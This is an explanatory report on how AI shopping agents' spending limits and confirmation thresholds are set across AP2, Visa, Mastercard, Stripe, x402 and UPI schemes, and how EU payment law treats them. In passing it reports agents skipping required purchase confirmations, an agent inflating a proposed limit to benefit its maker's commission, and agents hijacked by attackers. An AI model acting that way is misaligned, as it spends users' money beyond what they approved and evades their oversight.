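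A good agent can see the price and the limit, so it would avoid the problem by asking the user about the extra $5 before it submits anything. The provider's check is there for an agent that has misread the price or that an attacker has taken over.

If the user is asleep, the mandate expires after the hour and the user doesn't get the shoes, whichever error the provider returned. Merchants can also interrupt a purchase that is well within the price limit. If a request doesn't name a specific product and the merchant is unsure what the user wants, the merchant can require the user to return and confirm.

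### Who chooses the amount

AP2 sets no default amount above which an agent must ask for confirmation, and it does not require a maximum. An open payment mandate must refer to its checkout mandate, but the amount range is optional. A credential provider could presumably refuse a mandate without an amount range.

The spending limits in AP2's documentation vary with the task. One user wants a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100, and another wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a traveller who sets a budget, lets the agent arrange flights and hotels, and approves both bookings together. Each limit is based on what the user thinks the purchase should cost, whereas a bank's €30 ceiling is the same for every purchase.

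In practice, the agent strongly influences the limit because it drafts the mandate. If the user says only "get me these shoes", the agent has to propose a maximum or leave it out. For shoes priced at $199, a maximum of $200 leaves a margin of $1, while a maximum of $250, "in case of delivery charges", leaves $51. Many users would approve the higher maximum without much thought, which would benefit the agent's maker if it earns commission.

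AP2 requires ordinary code, not a language model, to run the trusted surface, which displays the mandate and records the approval. This prevents the agent from describing a $200 limit in conversation and getting a signature on $2,000 without the larger figure appearing on the screen. The trusted surface can be part of a wallet, a bank's app, a phone's operating system or the shopping app itself.

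Either the user signs the mandate with a digital credential from a bank or other issuer, or the agent's provider signs it with its own key after the user approves. The shoe example appears to work the second way. Merchants and payment firms then have to trust the provider's word that the user saw and accepted the $200.

Even a perfectly faithful screen shows the user only what the agent drafted. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Mandate* that a valid signature does not by itself ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

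### The yes-or-no flag in version 0.1

In the first version of AP2, by contrast, a user who would be away signed an "intent mandate", while a user who was present signed a "cart mandate" for the exact items and price. Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, the code of a software library for these mandates, shows that an intent mandate contained a plain-language description of the purchase, an expiry time, optional lists of merchants and products, and a flag for whether the user must confirm the basket.

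The flag was set to yes by default, and only a mandate signed by the user could set it to no. The agent could then buy without asking again once the conditions were met. There was no field for an amount, so the confirmation threshold was in effect either zero or infinite. Any price limit had to go into the description, as in "red shoes under $200", and a person or language model then had to interpret it and decide, for example, whether the limit included delivery.

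Version 0.2 makes the limit a number that ordinary code can compare with the price. It also drops the flag, so asking the user is no longer the default. Whether the user is asked now depends on whether they signed open mandates and whether the purchase fits them.

Version 0.1 let the user require that items be refundable, but the conditions listed for version 0.2 do not include this. The omission matters because a wrong purchase costs far less if the user can return it. The merchant in the $199 example offers 30-day returns, but the mandate does not require them.

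Developers can define new conditions, including one for refunds, but at first many merchants would not recognise it and would have to treat it as failed. AP2 provides the "unresolved constraint" error for unknown conditions, among other cases, so a user who added a refund condition might get more confirmation requests until merchants recognised it.

### Cents or dollars

A limit that code can check is only safe if all the code uses the same units. AP2 defines the limits of the amount range as whole numbers of cents, and the shoe example follows this rule, with a maximum of 20000. But the short example beside the definition has a minimum of 10.00 and a maximum of 100.50, which make sense only in dollars. The version 0.2 documentation still contains this mismatch.

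A strict program that expects a whole number of cents would reject 100.50. A lenient one might read it as about one dollar and refuse almost everything. It is more dangerous if a developer copies the short example and treats amounts as dollars, because a limit of 20000 cents then becomes $20,000. The trusted surface and the credential provider may run on different companies' software, so the user could approve $200 on one company's screen while another company enforced a limit of $20,000.

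The budget condition has no stated unit. Its example is 1000.00, apparently in dollars, while payment amounts are in cents. A program that compared the two directly would find that 19,900 is more than 1,000 and refuse a $199 shoe under a $1,000 budget. If a developer wrote the same budget as 100000 cents and the provider read it as dollars, the agent would have $100,000 to spend. These errors are easy to fix, and a standards body would normally catch them, but a developer working from the current documentation could make either one.

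### Several agents spending one budget

To enforce a budget, someone also has to keep a running total of spending under the mandate, whereas an amount range can be checked using only the current payment. The payment history may be spread over several firms because AP2 lets one mandate cover several payment methods, such as a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. If a different provider handles each method and keeps its own total, each could approve $1,000 under the same $1,000 budget.

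Even when agents share a single total, they can overspend it if they check the balance at the same time. Suppose one agent is booking a flight and another a hotel, with $500 for the trip. Both check the balance, see $500, and spend $300 each. Neither has exceeded the limit it saw, but together they have spent $600.

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment service that avoids this by reserving money before the work starts. A coordinator assigns each agent an allowance in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Once the flight agent has claimed $300 of the $500, the hotel agent can claim at most $200.

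An agent that stops partway through a payment is harder to handle. If the flight agent has sent a payment and received no reply, pausing the agent does not recall the payment, which may go through minutes later. Therefore, if the agent had claimed its $300 allowance, the coordinator keeps that money reserved even after withdrawing the allowance. It frees only unclaimed allowances. If the airline never took the payment, the hotel agent still cannot use the $300, and the service has no automatic way to release it.

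Nandi and colleagues also proved when such a service can be sure that no further payment will happen. It must record every payment before permitting it, stop accepting new ones, and establish that each recorded payment has either gone through or can no longer do so. The computer-checked proof assumes that every payment passes through the service, so the guarantee fails if the agents can use a second card elsewhere.

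The proof covers individual payments, not sums of money, so the support for the $500 rule comes from software tests. In tests with a simulated payment provider, repeated requests from impatient agents did not cause double payments. One set of scripted agents sent 24 requests for eight payments, including invalid and repeated requests, and the service tried to collect each payment only once. Its spending ledger also accepts only whole numbers, so it would reject an amount such as 100.50 before any program could misread it.

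Like a pause, an expiry time may not stop a payment that the agent has already sent. The one-hour limit on the shoe purchase prevents the agent from starting a purchase after the hour ends, but a payment sent a minute before the deadline may still complete afterwards.

### Approving one purchase without raising the limit

When a user approves a purchase above the limit, the software has to decide how that approval affects the next purchase. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) work through a business example of this question in *Provable Authority*. They are executives of ChainIT, which is developing the system they describe, and the example is an illustration with no test results to support it.

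Jane, a finance director, can approve supplier payments up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She delegates a small part of that authority to a purchasing agent, which may pay approved cloud-services suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice without asking anyone. Later, when only $5,000 of the month's allowance is left, two $4,000 invoices arrive at the same time. The system reserves money for one and rejects the other.

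The agent then proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier. It may prepare this payment but not make it. Jane and a second approver must both approve the exact payment, including the account it goes to, and if anyone changes those details, both must approve it again. The agent's $5,000 and $25,000 limits still apply to the next invoice, because the $50,000 was paid on Jane's authority rather than the agent's.

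Blackburn and colleagues intend such approvals to be the exception, since confirming every payment "would make the delegation meaningless". Keeping the exceptions separate also stops the limit from creeping upwards. If each approval of a purchase 5% above the limit set a new limit, ten approvals would raise it from $200 to about $326 without the user ever deciding to trust the agent with that much.

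AP2 allows either outcome for the $205 shoe. If the returning user signs the finished checkout, they approve only that purchase, and the $200 mandate stays unchanged. If they sign a new open mandate with a maximum of $210, the agent can finish the purchase without them at any price up to $210. A button marked "Allow" could mean either, so the trusted surface needs to make clear whether the user is approving this purchase or a higher limit.

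## Who sets the cap in card, app and wallet schemes

AP2 lets the user and the agent that drafts the mandate set the amount or omit it. Of the other schemes that have appeared since 2025, some require the user to approve an amount for every task, while in others a wallet company or payment system sets a ceiling that the user cannot raise.

### Visa requires an amount in every instruction

In Visa Intelligent Commerce, the card network's scheme for agents, the customer approves an "instruction" that records what they want to buy. According to Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), written for a pilot version, each instruction must include a description, an end time and a spending cap called the "decline threshold".

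The guide's examples are school supplies for under $100, black running shoes for up to $150 and a flight from Austin to Chicago for up to $350. It gives no default or maximum. Because the amount is required, an agent has to ask for an amount or propose one when the customer says only "find me running shoes".

The customer approves the instruction before seeing any products. The agent then shows a selection, the customer picks shoes and a card, and the agent requests payment details from Visa. The identity check therefore covers the limit, and choosing the shoes needs no second check. In another account by Visa, a customer called Julie picks her shoes first and then approves the purchase with a passkey, a sign-in key that she unlocks on her own device. This single approval both authenticates Julie and confirms the purchase.

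Visa then makes two comparisons. It checks the agent's request for payment details against the instruction, and later the shop's payment request against the agent's request. With a $150 limit, an agent's request for $160 would fail the first check. If the agent requested payment details for $149 and the shop then tried to charge $160, the second check would fail. Lobo (2025), in *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce*, says the network checks each agent purchase in real time.

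A payment over the limit is refused, but the customer can raise the limit by changing the instruction. The agent must send details of an identity check with the change, as it did with the original instruction.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each payment or to the total. In *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, which connects agents to Visa's scheme, a customer approves $500 to "plan and book a trip to Europe" over about five weeks. A trip usually takes several bookings, and the guide implies that the agent can keep requesting single-use card details until the instruction expires. If the $500 limit applies to each booking, the agent could pay for a $480 flight and then a $300 hotel, but if it applies to the whole trip, the second payment would fail. Basis Theory offers no way to look up what an agent has spent with these card details, so a developer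 who wants to enforce a total has to get the figures elsewhere.

In the guide's next code sample, the agent uses the same European trip instruction to get card details for two "widgets" from Amazon at $99.99 each. The total is $199.98, so a check on the amount alone would let the request through. The sample uses placeholder data, though, and Visa might well refuse such a request.

### Mastercard lets the shop ask

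Mastercard launched its own scheme, Agent Pay, in April 2025 and promised that consumers would have "complete control" over what an agent could buy. In March 2026, it released *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification for a signed record of what consumers allowed, compatible with AP2.

The specification has two modes. In the "immediate" mode, the user reviews the finished basket and signs it, for example "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". That approval lasts about 15 minutes. In the "autonomous" mode, the user signs conditions, such as a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop, and the agent chooses the products. These conditions last between 24 hours and 30 days. The user can limit a single payment or set a budget for several.

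A month is long enough for an agent to wait for a sale, but also for the user to forget the limit or buy the racket themselves. Once the agent has chosen a purchase, it signs a final record that expires after about five minutes, so it cannot hold an approved basket for later.

Software can enforce the conditions on the amount, the payee and the merchant. The product's name, brand, colour and size are only "informational context". If the household's agent orders size 24 shoes for €199, the size mismatch will not by itself stop the payment, but the requested size will be on record for a later dispute. According to PYMNTS's *Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World* (2026), any party can challenge a payment it did not authorise through the existing chargeback process, in which the banks involved decide whether to reverse a card payment.

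Fourez (2026) writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that, in the autonomous mode, the shop can also consider whether to ask the user for another confirmation. The user's limit therefore doesn't determine whether the user is asked, since two shops could receive the same signed conditions and only one might ask. Letting the shop decide has some merit because it knows things the user may not have considered, such as whether a pair of shoes is final sale. But the shop loses the sale if the user doesn't reply, so it has a reason to ask only when it expects a chargeback.

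### OpenAI and Stripe cap the payment at the price

OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets people buy from a shop inside an assistant such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* explains how the spending limit works, using the protocol's September 2025 version. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* links to a later version, dated 17 April 2026.

When the buyer checks out, OpenAI sends the card details to the shop's payment provider with an "allowance" that specifies the maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. The provider returns a single-use token restricted to those limits, and OpenAI passes it to the shop to complete the sale.

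The agent sets the maximum to match the transaction total, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, so the buyer does not choose it. Worldpay, a payment processor that supports the protocol, similarly describes the value and expiry as "specified by OpenAI".

For the household's €199 shoes, the limit would be €199. This prevents the shop from charging €250, and a thief who stole the token could not use it at another shop. It does not stop an agent from choosing shoes that are too expensive, because a €900 pair would produce a €900 limit. The buyer can guard against that only by looking at the basket before checking out.

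The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a limit of $10 and expires 24 hours after it is created. The agent can cancel a token early. According to the billing company Lago, a payment fails if the token has expired or has no money left, and the seller then needs a new token to collect more.

These tokens can also carry risk scores for the shop, including the likelihood that the card is stolen or that a bot is using it, with a recommendation to block the payment or continue. A payment within the allowance can therefore still fail. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that Stripe has since made its tokens work with Visa's and Mastercard's. This means a single purchase could be subject to the limits of two schemes.

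### Link asks every time

Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, has a confirmation threshold of zero. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, an agent must send a "spend request" with the amount and at least 100 characters explaining the purchase. Once the customer approves it, the agent gets a payment credential, by default a single-use card number. Link says the customer must use a passkey, face or fingerprint each time, so €28 of groceries needs the same approval as a €480 flight.

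Any increase in the price needs another approval. In one of Stripe's examples, a pair of trail running shoes costs $120 plus $11 for delivery. If the agent had asked for approval of $120 before it learned the delivery charge, it would have to ask the customer again to approve the full $131. The customer's bank may then require a 3-D Secure challenge, which would interrupt the customer a third time.

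Customers have 30 minutes to respond, although Link gives the limit as ten minutes elsewhere on the same help page. Stripe's sample code may explain the discrepancy, because it has the agent check for a reply every two seconds, up to 300 times, which takes ten minutes. An agent that uses this code could stop waiting while the customer still has 20 minutes to approve.

Link limits how much an agent can spend per transaction, per day and over thirty days, even with the customer's approval. The limits depend on the customer's purchase behaviour and the agent they use, and the customer cannot raise them. The household's owner could approve the €480 flight with a fingerprint and still be unable to buy it through the agent if it exceeded one of these limits.

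Stripe's April 2026 post *Giving agents the ability to pay* says people will be able to set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without further approval. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* already advertises that users can "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". But the help page still requires approval for every purchase, and it is probably newer, because it lists five countries where the wallet is available while the advertisement lists only the US. The budget option may therefore not be generally available yet.

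### Stablecoin wallets and very small payments

Some agents pay with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Agents can use them to buy data or computing services with payments too small to be practical by card.

One common method is x402, a protocol that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, launched in May 2025. It is named after 402, the web's little-used code for "payment required". When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with the code and a price. The agent's software signs a payment and sends the request again.

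Asking the user each time would defeat the purpose, because at the 4 cents per prompt estimated from Yan's experiment, confirming a one-cent purchase would cost four times as much as the purchase itself. The limit therefore has to be in the software that controls the wallet. Coinbase's original JavaScript library for x402 refused any payment above $0.10 unless the developer changed the setting. That default was a developer's choice, and a user might never know it existed.

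With only a per-payment limit, an agent could still make 10,000 payments of $0.10 and spend $1,000. Coinbase's wallets for agents, launched in February 2026, therefore let the owner limit both each payment and the total for a session. With a $5 session limit, the agent could make only 50 payments of $0.10 per session.

Dakota, a stablecoin payments company, supports standing budgets. A mandate can limit the amount and number of payments within a set period, both to each payee and across all payees. The software denies any payment that exceeds a limit.

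That denial can come too late to prevent a missed payment. Suppose an agent has $350 left in its budget on Monday and schedules a $400 payment for Friday. Unless the agent checks its remaining budget first, nobody will learn of the shortfall until the payment fails on Friday and the supplier goes unpaid. Dakota advises developers to make this check before scheduling any payment, which here would give the agent four days to ask its owner for a larger budget.

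### India's ceilings on delegated payments

India sets the limit centrally. Its instant payment system, UPI, has a feature called UPI Circle that lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else, such as a relative. When the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, launched it in August 2024, there were two versions:

- With full delegation, the other person could pay without asking, up to ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month, about €54 and €160 at the time.
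- With partial delegation, the account holder had to approve every payment.

The account holder could lower the monthly limit but not raise it. UPI Circle's delegates were people, but the question of who sets the cap also arises when the delegate is a software agent. In October 2025, the National Payments Corporation of India, OpenAI and the Indian payment company Razorpay announced a pilot of agent payments over UPI in ChatGPT.

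Under the full delegation limits, the household could leave a weekly €28 grocery order to its delegate, since even five orders in a month would cost about ₹13,000. The shoes and the flight would both exceed the limits but would still be possible under partial delegation, so the ceiling only determines which purchases need the account holder's approval.

India's older rule on recurring charges similarly lets customers approve a charge above the ceiling. In both cases, a limit applies even to customers who have never thought about one.

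### Shopping products that wait for a price

Some shopping tools track an item's price until it drops to a target the user sets. Google and Amazon both introduced one in November 2025. When the price drops, Google notifies the user, who has to confirm the purchase and delivery details before Google buys the item. Amazon's auto-buy feature places the order without asking again.

Visa has described a similar use for its own scheme. In an example from The Shortcut's *Visa is testing AI agents that automatically shop for you*, an agent buys a flight if the fare falls below $400 and the trip has no stopovers or overnight flights.

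A target price differs from the limits described so far because the agent responds to a higher price by waiting, without refusing the purchase or asking the user. With a $400 target for a flight, it waits at $401 and buys at $399. The target also reflects what the user thinks the flight is worth, which may have little to do with when they want to be consulted. Someone might consider $400 a good price and still want to check the departure time before paying.

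Asking first, as Google does, protects the user from a purchase they no longer want, but the offer may end before they reply.

A product that is supposed to ask for confirmation must do so reliably. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that Operator, its first web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation in 92% of test cases where it should have. At that rate, an agent making three purchases a week would skip a required confirmation about once a month. Operator is an old system, and the tests covered other risky actions as well as purchases. But the newer shopping models that Shimizu and colleagues tested also sometimes bought without asking when a participant's written policy should have stopped them.

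Link avoids this weakness because the wallet prompts the user for approval, and an agent that doesn't request approval has no card number to pay with. Amazon's feature avoids it by having the user give the only approval at the start.

### Comparing the schemes

The table compares the main limits. Link has two rows because the customer's approval and the wallet's own limit apply separately.

| Scheme | Who chooses the amount | What it covers | How long it lasts | If the price is higher |
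|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | User | One task, perhaps with several payments | Until the end time in the instruction | Refused until the user changes the instruction |
| Mastercard, autonomous mode | User | One payment or a budget | 24 hours to 30 days | Fails the check |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Agent, by copying the total | One checkout | Until the token expires | Payment fails |
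| Link, customer's approval | Agent proposes, customer approves | One purchase | 30 minutes to respond | Customer must approve the new total |
| Link, wallet's limit | Link | Each payment, day and thirty days | Ongoing | Refused |
| Original x402 library | Developer, $0.10 by default | One payment | Until the developer changes it | Refused |
| UPI Circle, full delegation | Payment system sets the maximum, user may go lower | Each payment and month | Ongoing | Account holder must approve under partial delegation |

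Most of these limits belong to one of five types. The first is a threshold of zero, where the user confirms every purchase, as with Link's customer approval and Google's confirmation. The second is an amount the user sets for a task, as in Visa's instructions and Amazon's target prices. The third is a standing budget, such as Dakota's mandates and Coinbase's session limits. The fourth is a ceiling set by the payment system, as in UPI Circle. The fifth has no fixed amount, because the card issuer uses risk software to decide whether to allow or challenge each payment. Lobo says Visa gives agent purchases their own identifiers so that banks can apply adapted risk rules. A bank could therefore challenge a $50 purchase that is within the user's $150 limit.

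Three of the arrangements do not fit. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the agent copies the limit from the price, so nobody has decided how much is too much. Mastercard lets the shop decide whether to ask. A software developer, rather than the user or a regulator, set the $0.10 default in the x402 library. Link's own limit is also hard to classify, because it is a ceiling set by the wallet but varies with the customer's behaviour, like a risk score.

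The five types do not cover these cases because they mix who chooses the amount with what it covers. A standing budget, for example, could come from the user, an employer or a wallet company. It is more useful to state both for each limit. The chooser may be the user, the maker of the agent or its software, the shop, the payment scheme or its regulator, or the issuer. The amount may cover one payment, one task or a period of time.

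Several parties can cap the same purchase, and the lowest cap determines the most that can be spent. Suppose the household's owner sets a limit of €250 for the shoes, but the wallet allows only €150 per payment. The €199 purchase fails, and it would still fail if the owner raised their limit to €300. A refusal should therefore identify the limit that caused it, or the owner may keep changing the wrong setting.

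If the wallet, the shop and the bank each decide separately that a shoe purchase needs a check, the agent's owner may have to respond three times. Each party can consider its own request reasonable because none of them sees all the interruptions. Meanwhile, the owner may start approving requests without looking.

### Who should choose

The case for letting users choose is that they differ. In the earlier illustration, the right threshold ranged from about €21 for someone with little spare money to €250 for someone who approves nearly everything. A regulator cannot tell these people apart or know their circumstances, such as whether a household is buying shoes for a wedding on Saturday and has no time to return them.

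The case against letting users set the cap is that many will not choose carefully, and most may keep the default, as they do with contactless limits. An AI agent can also propose the number itself, and its developer may have copied it from a code sample. The sample instruction in Visa's guide has a decline threshold of $10,000, a weekly recurrence and the prompt "Authorize payment to Best Buy". Developers do copy sample code, and a hurried customer might approve these values even though they aren't meant as advice to shoppers.

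A central ceiling is easy to explain and protects people who never look at the setting, but it goes out of date. India's general limit on recurring charges rose more than sevenfold in about three years, so either the first figure was too low or the bank became more comfortable with the risk. People who wanted to automate larger bills had to wait for the change.

The loss from a number that doesn't suit a user depends on whether it is a confirmation threshold or a spending cap. Suppose a regulator required every agent to ask about purchases above €62.50, the illustration's threshold for an attentive user, and only those. A household hurt three times as much by a loss would not be asked about a €40 purchase. Asking would have been worth 96 cents to the household and cost 50 cents, so it loses 46 cents. A user who approves nearly everything would be asked about a €100 purchase. The question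 would save that user 20 cents and cost 50 cents, for a loss of 30 cents. Both losses are small on any one purchase.

A careless spending cap rarely matters, but when it does, the loss can be large. If an attacker takes over an agent with a €2,000 cap when €250 would have been enough, the household can lose an extra €1,750. This favours dividing the decision. Users, or software that learns their preferences, could decide when the agent asks, while a scheme or regulator caps what it can spend without asking.

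The strength of that argument depends on what happens to purchases above the cap. Under UPI Circle, the account holder can still approve them one by one, so a cap that is too low causes some delay and perhaps a missed offer. Link's own cap is stricter because the customer cannot raise it, even after approving the purchase. Someone who regularly books €480 flights would have to book them without the agent.

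It also matters who sets the cap. A payment company that earns a fee on each purchase gains from a high cap, unless it also has to refund mistaken purchases. A regulator has no sales to lose, but it may take years to change a cap that an app could change overnight.

Software could also make users less likely to set a careless limit while leaving the choice to them. For shoes listed at €199, it could suggest a limit of €210 and require the user to type any higher figure. But a limit tied to the price rises with whatever the agent has picked, which is also the weakness of the OpenAI and Stripe token. The suggestion would need a second number that does not depend on the price, such as the most the household has ever spent on shoes.

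## Whether approving a limit counts as approving the purchase

A spending cap can also become evidence against the person who set it. Suppose the household's owner asks for running shoes in size 42, sets a limit of €250, and passes SCA with a phone and a fingerprint. Two days later, the agent spends €199. If the owner disputes the charge, the payment provider could argue:

1. The owner passed SCA when setting the limit.
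2. The purchase is within the limit.
3. Therefore, the owner authorised the purchase.

This argument has two unstated premises: that people can legally consent to purchases nobody has chosen yet, and that price is the only condition that matters.

### What the first check proves

A successful check is good evidence that the account holder was present when the limit was set, but it does not settle a dispute. Under the compromise text of the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which the Council of the EU published in April 2026, the provider must prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment, and successful SCA is not necessarily enough. The provider must also ask the customer what happened before deciding, and cannot treat the customer's silence as an admission.

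*Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, a consultancy's guide for banks, recommends supporting SCA with other evidence, such as data about the customer's behaviour and device (Sartor and Orban, 2026). This evidence could help show who set the limit, but it would help less with the later purchase, because the behaviour recorded then is the agent's.

The fingerprint check may not have counted as SCA. The payer's provider is responsible for applying SCA, so a check in a shopping app counts only if the provider has arranged for the app to carry it out.

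### Consent to a purchase nobody has chosen

EU law lets a payer consent in advance to a series of payments but does not specify how narrowly the payer must define the series. Approving €250 for one pair of shoes and approving €2,000 a month for anything could therefore both count as consent.

The payer and the provider, which for a card is the issuer, must agree on how the payer gives consent. Ashurst's *AI Powered Payment Agents*, a law firm's briefing, warns that it may not be enough for the payer to tell a shop or another company that an agent can use the card. Under the PSR text, a payer can also consent through the payee or through a payment initiation service, a regulated firm that starts bank transfers for customers. If the agent's maker is neither the payee nor such a service, it would need the issuer to accept the arrangement.

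The premise about price is weaker. Taylor Wessing counts category, colour and size among the limits on the customer's consent, so it would treat a payment for size 24 shoes as unauthorised even at €199. But PSD2 (*Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2015) defines a payment transaction as a movement of funds "irrespective of any underlying obligations between the payer and the payee". Under this definition, the shoe size is part of the contract with the shop, and the owner consented only to the transfer of money. Similarly, someone who orders the wrong size by hand has still authorised the payment.

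Taken too far, that argument implies that only the price matters, so an owner who asked for shoes would also have authorised a €199 blender. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) takes a middle position, predicting that disputes will depend on whether the user authorised the specific payee, the amount and the timing. The blender would probably fail that test if it came from a shop the owner had not approved, but the size 24 shoes could pass.

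### Dynamic linking

Even if the owner's consent covers the later purchase, the earlier check may not. For remote payments, EU and UK rules require dynamic linking, which ties the check to an exact amount and payee. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation, the payer must be told both, and the check must produce a code that works only for that amount and payee. This prevents a criminal from turning a €199 payment to a shoe shop into a €1,999 payment to someone else.

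An open limit leaves out the exact amount, the payee, or both. "Up to €250 for running shoes" specifies neither. AP2's example mandate, for up to $200 at Demo Merchant, specifies the payee but not the exact amount. By the time the agent knows both, the owner is no longer there to complete an authentication check. Sartor and Orban call strict compliance at that point "structurally impossible".

Two special cases in Article 5 come closer to an open limit. If a card payment's final amount is unknown, as with a hotel deposit, the code can cover the exact sum the payer agrees to have blocked. An owner might agree to block €250 at a named shop, which would then charge €199. For a batch of payments, one code can cover the total and the named payees. The household could approve its groceries, shoes and flight together for €707. Both cases require named payees, so neither helps an agent that is still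 deciding where to buy.

A payment without valid SCA can still be authorised, so an owner who consented owes the €199 even though the provider broke the authentication rules. The missing check matters to the owner mainly when consent is in doubt, because under PSD2 a provider that did not require SCA generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment.

Giving the agent a PIN or password would not solve the problem. Customers must take reasonable steps to keep these secret, and Ashurst notes that their contracts usually forbid sharing them. An owner who shared them could lose the right to a refund.

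### A fresh check, or a charge by the shop

The safest approach legally is to have the owner authenticate at checkout, when the bank's app can show the exact amount and payee. But the owner then has to be available for every purchase that needs SCA. David Tilbury, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, says that an agent that asks about every small action offers little advantage over an ordinary checkout.

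The shop could instead take the payment under a mandate from the customer. Under the PSR text, payments that the payee initiates need no SCA to the extent that they happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

Ashurst lists merchant-initiated payments among the options for agents, as do Sartor and Orban. Berryman rules them out because the customer triggers the payment, and a recital in PSD3, the PSR's companion directive, supports that view. The recital, included in *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (Council of the EU, 2026), separates payments initiated by the payee from those initiated by the payer "or on his/her behalf". When an agent orders shoes for its owner, the payment seems to belong in the second group, although the recital does not mention AI.

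The merchant-initiated route fits better if the shop itself decides when to charge, as with a weekly delivery from one supermarket. The PSR text creates a similar arrangement for recurring bank transfers. The payer and payee agree on the frequency and amounts, including when the amounts may vary, and the payer passes SCA once. The payee then requests each transfer, which must not require any further action by the payer to start. If the household's agent fills a different basket each week, it is unclear whether its order counts as such an action.

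Neither arrangement would help much with the shoes, because the owner would need an agreement with every shop the agent might choose.

### Exemptions and delegated authentication

The low-value and TRA exemptions have ceilings, but the trusted-payee exemption does not. If the owner passed SCA to add an airline to the list of trusted payees, the agent could buy the €480 flight from that airline without another check. Pinsent Masons and Ashurst both suggest this route. It suits shops that a household uses regularly, but not a search for the cheapest seller.

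Sartor and Orban suggest adding AI platforms to the list of trusted payees. If the platform receives the money and then pays the shop, the list no longer controls which shops the agent can use. An exemption from authentication also doesn't count as the owner's consent.

Delegated authentication moves the check to another firm, such as a phone wallet or the agent's app. Under the PSR text, the payer's provider must have an outsourcing agreement with a technical firm that provides and verifies the elements of SCA. Sartor and Orban say the provider remains responsible for applying SCA correctly. According to the European Parliament's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026), a technical firm that fails to support SCA could also be liable, but only for direct financial damage up to the amount of the transaction, which is at most €199 for the shoes.

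Tilbury suggests that completing SCA when signing up for an agent service could authorise the agent's later payments. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by another law firm, proposes tokens that attest to an earlier SCA check and are limited in time and scope. Such a token could show that the owner passed SCA on Monday and allowed the agent to spend up to €250, but not that the owner had seen the €199 price and the shop's name, as dynamic linking requires. Freshfields acknowledges that current rules do not explicitly cover authentication started by anything other than a person, and says firms may need guidance from regulators.

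### The Payment Services Regulation

The PSR is close to adoption. The Parliament's economic committee approved the agreement on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council has adopted its position, so the full Parliament must now hold a second reading. Berryman says the committee's chair has promised to recommend accepting the text without changes.

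The regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication, and most of it will apply 21 months later, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026). If the EU published it in mid-January 2027, most of it would apply from early November 2028. PSD2 governs disputes until then.

The PSR would give customers 18 months to report an unauthorised payment, up from 13 under PSD2. The provider would normally have to refund the payment by the end of the next business day. A provider with good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer could take 15 business days to investigate.

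Refunds for authorised payments are more limited. Under PSD2, a customer can reclaim a payment initiated by or through the payee if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the charge was higher than the customer could reasonably have expected. The customer has eight weeks to request a refund. A household that usually pays its supermarket €28 might recover an unexpected charge of €90, but an owner who set a €250 limit could not easily argue that €199 for shoes was unexpectedly high. The PSR text also applies most of its refund rules for payee-initiated payments to the new recurring transfers.

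The PSR text also requires providers to monitor payments for fraud. If a payer suffers a loss and the payer's provider cannot show that both providers monitored the transaction, that provider must refund the payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. Read literally, this could give the owner a refund for an authorised purchase, such as shoes in the wrong size, even though fraud monitoring would not have caught the mistake.

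Banks would have little freedom to block purchases just because they look odd. A bank must carry out an authorised payment that meets the customer's contract terms, unless it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or another law prevents it. An unusual payment is not suspicious for that reason alone, so if an agent ordered eleven pairs of shoes, the bank might need other evidence before it could stop the payment.

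The European Banking Authority (EBA) would have a year from the regulation's entry into force to draft new standards for strong customer authentication and its exemptions. It may base exemptions on fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. The list does not include whether a person or an agent placed the order, although the EBA might treat agents as a separate channel.

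### Asking the owner for a higher limit

Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026) lists "changes to spending limits" among the actions that will require SCA, but the legal text mentions only increases. Lowering a limit from €250 to €150 would not require SCA under this provision, although logging in to the bank account might.

When a customer raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours by default. The customer can change this delay or opt out of it, but either change takes effect only after the existing delay has passed. Until the higher limit applies, the provider must refuse any payment above the old limit and explain why it refused the payment and how to change the limit.

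Suppose the limit on the owner's card is €200 and delivery brings the price of the shoes to €205. The agent asks for a higher limit at 14:00, and the owner passes SCA immediately. The bank still cannot make the payment until 18:00, and it may then need a separate SCA check for the purchase. The owner could face two checks and a four-hour wait because the price is €5 above the limit. If the agent were buying a flight and the fare expired at 16:00, the owner would miss that fare.

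The text has no exception that lets the owner approve a single purchase above the limit. The owner would have to raise the limit to €205 and then remember to lower it.

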